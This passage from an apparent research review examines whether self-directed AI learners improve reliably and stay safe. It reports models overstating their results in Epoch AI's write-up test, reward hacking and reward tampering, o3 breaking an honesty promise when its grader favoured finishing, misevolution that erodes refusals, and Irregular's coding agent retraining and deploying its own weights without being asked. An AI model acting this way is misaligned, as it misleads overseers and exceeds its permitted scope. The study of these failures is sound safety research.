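GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the same 25 games range from 13% to 95%, with the same weights throughout. NVIDIA writes that AVO raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but these two scores may not be comparable, because the 30% seems to be the official leaderboard score, which would come from different and probably harder games. Sol's official score was lower on the semi-private games than on the public ones.

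A harness can also contain so much human knowledge about particular games that the model has little left to learn. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its hand-made harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The results for Schema and AVO come only from public games, so there is some doubt about how well those harnesses would do elsewhere. Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence because it comes from unpublished games and from a harness that supplies memory but no strategy.

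Better models matter as well. With ARC Prize's own harness, the best score rose from below 1% to 81.2% in nine months. Models have also taken over work that the harness used to do. Schema's developers told the model to write the rules as a program, whereas Opus 5 built simulators in Berman's environment without being asked. Karten's *Continual Harness* goes further by letting the model refine its own prompt, store memories and write reusable skills during a game, so the model also makes part of the updating decision.

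Systems that use much less computation still lag behind. Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, which requires entries to run offline under strict limits on computation. The $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

### Choosing experiments

The games are small and respond at once, while an experiment in a laboratory or a data centre can take days. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested whether models can choose such experiments well, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so differences in programming skill could not affect the result.

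Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt by any of 24 experts on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computation, so it would have needed about 100 hours of processor time to match a result that took the best expert 230. They found that this efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best models at the start of the period were well behind the experts.

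TasteVal measures how well a system collects data and, to some extent, how well it judges what the data show. This is active learning without a formula for choosing which data to collect, so the model has to rely on something like a researcher's intuition. People chose the eight problems and decided what counted as progress, and the experiments did not change the model's weights.

### Inventing a training method

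Epoch AI described a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026). Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one that they had not seen, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%.

Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. The test involves deciding how to update a system and whether to approve the result, two parts of self-directed learning that ARC-AGI-3 hardly covers. A system that relied on its own inflated report could adopt a training method that barely works.

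Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent a method themselves.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema, but its skill at discovering rules did not carry over, plausibly for several reasons. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a solution that people have already found, rules simple enough to fit into a short program, and actions that take effect immediately. A researcher looking for a better training method gets expensive and often noisy results, and doesn't know in advance whether an idea can work. ARC Prize has noticed a similar gap, and its next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can both apply known ideas and create new ones.

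### Are broad self-directed learners decades away?

In March 2026, the same month ARC-AGI-3 appeared, Dupoux and colleagues published their view that fully autonomous learners of broad scope were probably decades away. Models have since gone from failing the benchmark to completing it, which is a good reason to revisit that view.

Success at these games does not refute it. Dupoux and colleagues point out that learning by acting is easy when there are few possible actions and the state of the world is easy to track, as in chess or video games. An ARC-AGI-3 agent has a handful of actions, sees the whole grid and gets a clear signal when it finishes a level. A robot in a kitchen has many possible actions, sees only part of its surroundings and gets no clear signal when it has finished a task. Dupoux and colleagues also have in mind a learner that moves freely between ways of learning. A toddler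 with a new toy may explore it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or imagine what else the toy could do. The games reward only some of this, and an agent can do well in them without retaining anything it learned for later use.

However, the results weaken one of their reasons for expecting slow progress, which is that current systems lack the flexible switching between learning modes that their controller, System M, would provide. In Berman's environment, Opus 5 switched on its own between exploring, writing a model of the game and planning inside that model. It was trained with ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning, and had no separate controller. At least on a computer, a general model with a good memory can already do part of System M's job.

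The estimate of "decades" therefore looks too long for learning in software, where systems improved greatly within months and can run experiments cheaply. It may still be right for machines that have to learn perception, movement and social skills from raw experience, since neither the games nor the research tasks involve a body. In all of these tests, people also choose what the system should learn. To test whether an agent can make that choice well, researchers would have to leave it in one environment for a long time without an assigned goal, then measure whether what it chose to learn was useful.

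## How reliable is what a system teaches itself?

In ARC-AGI-3, a wrong idea about the rules rarely lasts, because the result of a later move contradicts it. Outside such games, a system can teach itself something false and never find out. For example, a hotel robot might conclude that guests from the morning train prefer quiet rooms and give them quiet rooms from then on. It may never see evidence that it was wrong.

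Self-made lessons tend to correct a model's errors when something outside the model determines whether an answer is right, and to entrench them when the model's own judgement is the only check. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides training without human labels into two kinds. In one, the reward comes from an outside check, such as running a program or checking a proof. In the other, it comes from the model's confidence or from agreement among its answers. A proof checker applies the same standard however strong the model is, whereas a reward based on the model's own answers shifts whenever the model changes.

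External checks have gaps too. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on a case they leave out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, notes that a model can benefit from such a gap only if it is capable enough to produce an answer that exploits it. A verifier that works well early in training may therefore fail once the model has improved.

A model's own judgement can also be good enough where checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking that 4 × 6 + 1 makes 25 is easy. Models that judged their own solutions improved far more than models rewarded for confidence. Their verdicts became less accurate around training step 200, as the models began to exploit weaknesses in their own checking, but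 accuracy then recovered.

### Learning from majority votes

When answers are hard to check, a system can learn from the answer it gives most often. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. It then trains the model on 32 of the attempts, with a reward of 1 for those that match that answer and 0 for the rest.

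Training without any solutions raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. After training, its single answers were right more often than the original model's majority votes.

A simple example shows when voting helps. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability p, independently each time. The probability that the majority of five answers is right is

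$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Probability that one answer is right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

More votes make the result more predictable, but they only help if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the error from an unlucky sample shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. More votes don't reduce the error when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and the system generally can't detect this error without outside help, because a wrong majority can be as large as a right one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered the accuracy of small models on most hard science problems. Neither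 the level of agreement nor the model's uncertainty about its next word showed which problems these were.

Training then strengthens whatever the majority was. If p is the share of answers that match the majority, He and colleagues show that one round of training moves this share towards

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its previous version. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2 and each round goes all the way, a majority of 60% grows to 75%, 86% and 92% in three rounds, whether or not it is right. In an experiment with 25 separate mathematics problems and a reward for confidence, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct in only three cases. In the other 22, the model just became more confident.

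This makes the gains on AIME 2024 puzzling, since the most common answer was right on only 37% of the problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were nevertheless correct. Suppose three of ten attempts give the same wrong answer and the other seven give seven different wrong answers. The three that agree are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven get 0, as they would have if they had been scored against the right answer.

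That explanation seems incomplete. In the example, 70% of the rewards are correct, but the only answer that training makes more likely is 3. Part of the gain probably comes from the model developing better habits on problems it could already solve some of the time, then applying them to others. He and colleagues found that improvement carried over to other problems even when they trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly every majority answer was wrong. The model got no better at those problems but improved on two separate tests. The method is weaker where the model lacks the necessary knowledge. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, it raised a smaller model's score by 45 percentage points at the easiest level and by 17 at the hardest.

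### Collapse after early success

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same kind of reward on larger collections of problems. On one collection of about 17,400, accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did when the reward used true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. Always giving the same answer maximizes this reward, because every vote is then unanimous.

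He and colleagues tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and tuned each one. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. One reward led to ever shorter answers, and two others led to repetitive text. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

The risk of collapse depends heavily on the amount of training data. Training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause collapse, but training on 512 or more did. With few problems, the model soon settles on an answer to each one and has nothing more to gain. This explains why test-time training on 30 competition problems can be safe. A system that learns throughout its deployment keeps getting new questions, so it lacks this protection.

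Shafayat and colleagues suggest three remedies. Developers can stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of the collection was enough. They can take the votes from a fixed, earlier copy of the model, which kept training stable and worked about as well. They can also train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes another safeguard, which activates when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes. This safeguard still relies on the model's own answers, so it can't correct an error that the model makes consistently.

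### Gains from random rewards

A rising score doesn't prove that the lessons were correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers. The random rewards that improved Qwen models' scores often had no effect on those of Llama3 or OLMo2.

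Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to a detail of GRPO, the training method, that limits how far each update can change the model. They show that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do. In this case, the model often reasoned by writing code without running it, and random rewards raised the share of answers that did this from 65% to over 90%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had already seen the MATH-500 test. They gave it the first 60% of each problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It completed none on a test published after its release. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, true rewards produced steady gains, random rewards did not, and rewarding wrong answers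 quickly damaged the model.

Memorisation may not be the whole explanation, because models outside the Qwen family also gained from random rewards in a study cited by *Checking the Checkers*, a review that treats the question as open. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, which suggests that this kind of training draws out abilities the model already has.

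These findings cast doubt on many reported gains from self-training. Zuo and colleagues got their best-known result with the same Qwen model, and Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 problems from memory. However, majority voting raised a Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%, and memorisation is a much less likely explanation there. To find out how much a system has taught itself, researchers need to compare it with a copy trained on random rewards, use more than one family of models, and test on problems newer than the models.

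### Training on generated data

Self-directed learners often write their own training examples, and errors can build up when models train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the models gradually stop producing examples of rare events and their behaviour narrows, a process called model collapse.

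Rare cases can disappear from a model's generated training data by chance alone. Suppose one hotel guest in 100 asks for a room without steps, and a model generates 100 practice conversations for its successor. The probability that none of them contains this request is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a successor trained only on those conversations won't learn about the request, and neither will later models trained the same way.

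Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this experiment assumes developers throw the original data away. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, the error on test stories rose with each new model. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed the same or fell.

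They also studied a simple statistical model in which each generation fits a line to noisy data from the last. If the first fit has an error of $E_1$, the error after n generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1, \qquad E_{\text{keep}} = E_1 \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if each new batch replaces the old data, and about 1.55 times if the old data is kept. With the old data kept, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the original, however many generations follow, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total.

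The reply has limits. Its language models had at most 125 million weights. In a test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly even when the original data remained in the training set, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that existing proofs of full recovery depend on a growing supply of real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that training data that are just 0.1% synthetic can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows.

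These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers use "collapse" in different senses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit. Keeping the original data prevents that, but doesn't guarantee that a model will keep improving. To keep improving, a self-directed learner needs new information, either from the world or from a verifier that rejects bad examples. AlphaProof could learn from its own attempts at millions of mathematical problems because a proof checker determined which proofs were valid.

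### Biased samples and false causes

Even data from the real world can mislead a system that chooses what to observe. Suppose a hotel robot offers guests a tour and stops offering it if the first guest refuses. If 70% of guests would accept, 30% of such robots will give up on a popular service and never collect the data that would correct them. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research showing that biased selection can also speed up model collapse.

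A system's choices can also create misleading correlations. Suppose another robot gives maps mainly to guests staying for a week, 90% of whom are satisfied with their stay, compared with 50% of guests staying one night. The map makes no difference to either group.

| | Staying a week | Staying one night | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a map | 72 of 80 satisfied | 10 of 20 satisfied | 82% |
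| Got no map | 18 of 20 satisfied | 40 of 80 satisfied | 58% |

The robot could conclude that maps raise satisfaction by 24 percentage points. It has measured P(satisfied | map), but it needs P(satisfied | do(map)), the probability of satisfaction if it gives a guest a map regardless of who the guest is. Collecting more data in the same way would make the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion. If it handed out maps at random, about 70% of guests would be satisfied whether or not they got one.

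A system therefore learns about causes from its actions only if it varies those actions for reasons unrelated to the outcome, or accounts for its reasons for choosing them. The random choices that MAGELLAN and similar systems make to explore can also provide this variation.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

A system can predict almost perfectly without learning the rule behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

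To find out whether it had learned the law of gravity, they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force depends on the two masses and their distance r:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A search for the formula that best described the model's answers gave a different result for each of five groups of solar systems, and none was right. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

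in which distance plays no part. The model seemed to have learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for orbits and little else. Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. When Vafa and colleagues asked for the position on the board, the answer was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real position. The models had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves.

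This is a particular problem for systems that choose what to study by their prediction errors or learning progress. Once such a system can predict the orbits, both rewards fall to almost nothing and it moves on without having learned the rule.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the model's design was partly to blame. The original version divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were close together, so it never represented distance accurately. With continuous coordinates and some noise in training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When its input was limited to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of gravitational forces.

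The change worked because a planet's next position depends only on its recent movement. The researchers already knew this from physics, but a system exploring an unfamiliar subject would have to discover how much of the past matters.

### False and planted material

A system that looks things up on the web depends on the honesty and accuracy of strangers. Comparing several pages helps only if they are independent. Suppose a robot is checking whether a museum opens on Mondays, starts with both answers equally likely, and assumes each page is right 80% of the time. If three independent pages list the museum as open, the odds that it is open are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If two of the pages copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1.

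This is the same weakness as in majority voting, where a model's answers share the model's mistakes. Anyone can exploit it to plant a falsehood by publishing the same claim on many pages. Machine-written pages make the problem worse, because a model may find its own mistake repeated in text that it or a similar model wrote, and take this as confirmation.

The harm lasts longer if the system saves the false claim in its notes, and longest if it trains its weights on the claim. O'Neill and colleagues found traces of forgotten facts, which suggests that a claim trained into the weights may be impossible to remove completely.

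### Checks that help

A held-out test uses questions that the system never trains on. A self-directed learner should also have no access to them, since it could otherwise find them while looking for material. Using the questions to choose between updates makes them a less reliable test of the one chosen. Suppose a system tries 20 updates that leave its true accuracy at 50%, and scores each on 100 new questions. By luck alone, the best update will probably score about 9 percentage points above its true accuracy. If the system keeps that update, it needs fresh questions to measure its real gain.

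Independent verifiers work best when their mistakes have different causes from the learner's. A proof checker or a physical measurement meets this condition better than a second copy of the same model. When no such check exists, a person can inspect a sample of the lessons. The system's own account isn't enough, as the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test showed.

A system that records its sources can undo a bad lesson. For each note or training example, the system can store its source, its date, and which later lessons rely on it. If a web page turns out to be false, the system can find everything it derived from that page. As a related measure against model collapse, *Context Collapse* recommends identifying machine-generated material and filtering it out. It is also safer to keep new claims in notes and train the weights on them only after they have been confirmed.

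Finally, the system can try to prove itself wrong. Random tests are a slow way to do this, since a rule that fails in 1% of cases will pass 100 random tests in a row 37% of the time. A more efficient way is to think of a rival rule and test a case where the two predict different results. Vafa and colleagues did this by asking about forces, which a model that had learned only the shapes of orbits could be expected to get wrong. The hotel robot could withhold the map from every second guest staying for a week. If those guests were just as satisfied, that would show its theory about maps was wrong.

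## Does a system remain safe as it learns?

A lesson can be accurate and still make a system's behaviour worse. Suppose a hotel robot notices that guests who get a refund give higher ratings. This may well be true, but the hotel loses money if the robot starts offering refunds to guests who never complained. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution, a harmful change in an agent's behaviour that arises from its own self-improvement. It can happen without an attacker or harmful training data.

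They describe an agent as a set of four parts that can change: a language model, a memory, tools, and a workflow, which is the sequence of steps in which the agent calls models and combines their answers. If θ stands for all four parts, τ for the record of what the agent did in a task, and r for the feedback it received, an update rule f produces the next version of the agent:

$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r)$$

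Developers choose f to improve the agent's performance on its tasks, so this process doesn't protect safety unless the tasks or the feedback also reflect it.

### Changes to the model

Shao and colleagues first tested models that had trained on tasks they had made themselves. Four came from Absolute Zero and had practised only on short programs. A fifth, with 70 billion weights, came from AgentGen, a method that uses language models to generate environments and planning tasks. Most of the tests were harmful requests, such as the 400 in the HarmBench collection. All five models responded safely less often after self-training than before. The researchers also ran Absolute Zero's training themselves for 200 steps and tested the models every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually over the run.

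SEAgent, a system that practises using unfamiliar software, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training on its own curriculum, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

### Changes to memory

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same. SE-Agent (a different system from SEAgent) is a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, and had it work on real software bugs for three rounds. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with its saved strategies in the context. It refused 54.4% of them, compared with 99.4% before it had any saved strategies.

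The agent produced the harmful code for 33 of 160 requests (20.6%), up from 1 (0.6%), while its refusals fell from 159 to 87. In the other 40 cases, it neither refused nor produced the code, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm.

Another experiment tested whether agents learn bad habits from their successes. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply, because that advice had worked well in the past. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, made choices that fitted the history but harmed the user or the business. None of the models did so without the history.

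The refund example comes from the same experiment. A customer service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60, then collapsed, so a safety check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found in the logs that shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

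### Changes to tools and workflows

To test the tools that agents write and reuse, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool, and in the second, using that tool carelessly could cause a security problem. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of these, the tool was faulty, and in the rest, the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. For example, one agent wrote a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

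Agents were even worse at rejecting dangerous tools from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 27 of 371 samples, and the worst refused one.

The workflow test used AFlow, a program that rearranges an agent's steps to improve its score on coding problems. At first, the workflow had one step, in which the model wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of changes, the best version wrote three answers and combined them. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of harmful results rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

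Nobody reading this workflow would have noticed anything dangerous in it. The researchers found that its last step tended to pick the most detailed answer, and a refusal contains little detail. Making several attempts also lowers the chance that every answer is a refusal. If a model refuses 36.3% of the time and makes three independent attempts, it refuses all three times only about 4.8% of the time.

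### Attempts to repair the damage

Most of the remedies that Shao and colleagues tried were single sentences in the agent's instructions. For memory, they told the agent that past experiences were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. For the workflow, they told the agent to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

| Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
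|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with memory: harmful results | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Service and other agents with memory: unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Changed workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Changed workflow: harmful results | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

All of these helped somewhat, but none restored the agent's original level of safety. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

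The best result came from telling agents to assess a project's safety before turning it into a tool. Refusals of malicious projects rose from 7.3% to 69.0% with one model and from 2.7% to 68.5% with another. The agents could evidently detect much of the hidden code but hadn't looked for it.

### Limits of the study

The experiments show that agents often behaved unsafely after learning. They are weaker evidence that self-directed learning caused the unsafe behavior, because most lacked the comparison needed to isolate its effect.

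The Absolute Zero models, for example, needed a comparison with the same models trained for just as long on problems that people had chosen. Shao and colleagues cite research showing that safety training is often superficial and easily eroded, so any further training might have had the same effect. SE-Agent had pages of coding advice in its context during the second test and nothing in its place during the first. A test with an equal amount of unrelated text would have shown whether the content of the advice mattered. The experiment with hidden malicious code had no earlier and later versions of the agent to compare.

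The 40 memory cases have a better comparison, because the same models behaved safely without the memory. But people wrote those memories to make a harmful shortcut look attractive, so the result shows how models respond to a misleading record, not how often an agent's real experience would produce one. The refund agent did build its own record, but only in a single series of simulated conversations, and it was tested on ten requests at a time.

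Some of the models were small, and newer ones have since replaced all of them. But capability alone didn't make a model safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most unsafe choices of the models tested in the memory cases, and GPT-5 made the fewest.

*SEABench* (2026) accepts that the agents in the study became less safe on average, but points out that chance or factors unrelated to learning could explain individual failures. It presents a benchmark that follows agents with fixed weights over long periods and traces each failure to the change that caused it.

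### Later tests of misevolution

Other researchers have found similar problems with different methods. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing household chores in a simulator. It reports that their safety degraded when they were then tested on separate harmful instructions. The models' weights stayed fixed, so only the stored experience had changed.

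*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of whether a harmful lesson persists. Its agents save useful procedures as skills. In each of 25 episodes, an agent alternates between malicious tasks and related harmless ones. The researchers then delete everything except the skill library and give the agent three harmless tasks. Any harm in these tasks must have come through a saved skill, because the malicious instructions are gone.

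Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 wrote unsafe procedures into their skills, and 15 then caused harm in a new session. This is stronger evidence of cause than most of the 2025 study offers, but it concerns a somewhat different danger, since someone first had to give the agent malicious tasks. The six combinations that caused no harm in the new session show that an unsafe skill can be stored without having an effect, because the agent must also retrieve and follow it. They therefore propose checking skills both when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them for a later task.

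### A coding agent that retrained its own model

In these studies, someone had set up the agent to learn. In September 2026, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the AI security company Irregular, described a coding agent that started to learn on its own. The agent was part of a system that a business might run on its own computers, using an open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download. One copy of the model powered the agent. Another powered the application that the agent had to maintain, which translated ordinary requests into a database language.

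Irregular had invented the database language, so the model could not have learned it in training, and the application got every test request wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training or replacing the model. The agent could edit the application, but it also had access to the model's weights and training software, and could deploy a new model.

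The agent traced the errors to the model, trained it further, and installed the new version. Because both copies loaded the same weights, the change also affected future runs of the agent itself. In terms of the six decisions, people had chosen the goal, while the agent chose the training data, updated the weights and approved the result.

The agents' environment strongly affected their behavior. They were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious way to fix the application. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole process.

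Retraining also had effects unrelated to the repair. Irregular showed that a model updated this way could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, the update removed a refusal the model had learned earlier, and every service that used the model then had the same problem.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would in an ordinary company. An invented language makes retraining look unusually sensible, and few businesses would give a maintenance agent all the tools needed to replace a model. The agent also had no apparent aim of changing itself. It was trying to repair an application that happened to run on the same weights.

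### Rewards that stand in for something else

Dupoux and colleagues' comparison with addiction suggests that one reason learning can shift a system's aims is that the signal driving the learning no longer indicates what it once did. Human-designed rewards have the same weakness. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it.

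Suppose a hotel gives its robot 1 point when a guest leaves satisfied, plus 0.1 points for each question it answers, because answers tend to satisfy guests. A guest who gets a clear answer asks once and leaves happy, which earns the robot 1.1 points, but one who gets vague answers may ask 15 times and leave annoyed, which earns it 1.5. A system that maximises its total points would give vague answers whenever they earn more, even though the hotel rewarded answers only as a means of satisfying guests. The refund agent's ratings were also a stand-in for the real goal.

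Models often find such gaps without any hint that they exist. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games with built-in loopholes. One game let the model exploit a measure that only approximated the real goal, another let it tamper with its reward, and a third had it evaluate its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes. The self-evaluation game is especially relevant because a self-directed learner may constantly have to judge its own success.

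### Goals that generalise wrongly

A system may learn the wrong goal even when its reward is perfect. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right, which earned it every reward in training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right. It was still good at avoiding obstacles, but it was pursuing a goal nobody had intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

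More training doesn't help if the coin never moves, because both goals then earn the same reward. A self-directed learner risks this problem whenever it chooses where to practise. If it practises only where two goals earn the same reward, it will never get evidence that distinguishes them.

Training can also strengthen habits that the reward does not target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology to describe how. Let T be the average level of a trait in a model's answers, such as how often the model agrees with the user. Each answer has a score s for the trait, and ω is how many times as likely that answer becomes after a training update. For traits visible in the answers themselves, the change is the covariance of the two:

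$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance between agreement and these multipliers is 0.1, and agreement rises from 50% to 60%. The increase is the same whether agreeing caused the higher reward or merely accompanied it.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and earned a reward only for correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Each question had four options, so following the training hints gave the right answer at least twice as often as guessing. That probably made it an attractive shortcut for a model that was poor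 at arithmetic.

The same mechanism might explain part of the decline in the Absolute Zero models. A refusal never solves a coding task, so training that rewards solutions may weaken the tendency to refuse in general. Shao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they observed that safety fell even when the self-made tasks contained nothing harmful.

Such changes can be partly predicted. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much reward it tended to earn compared with other answers to the same task. Behaviours that tended to earn more reward became more common, those that tended to earn less became rarer, and the rest stayed about as common as before. The two measurements together predicted how common a behaviour would become better than its starting frequency alone. However, forecasting a self-directed learner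 this way would require knowing which tasks it will set itself.

### Models that follow their grader

The goal of doing whatever the grader rewards fits nearly every training environment. A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers, and a model that reasons about its grader and acts accordingly is a reward-seeker. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through actions its designers didn't intend. A model that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is reward hacking, though it has no concept of a grader. A model that could cheat on a test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, although it behaves as intended.

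Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker gives the same answers as a model that shares the developers' aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each following its grader, the model is responding to what it believes will earn reward.

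The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Difference |
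|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could therefore be more honest than the early one, provided it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend on average across 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless matters of style. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

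They expect such a model to become unpredictable once it has no grader to follow. After deployment, a self-directed learner would often have no grader, or would be learning from one it had built itself. Further training may not remove the problem, since a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks.

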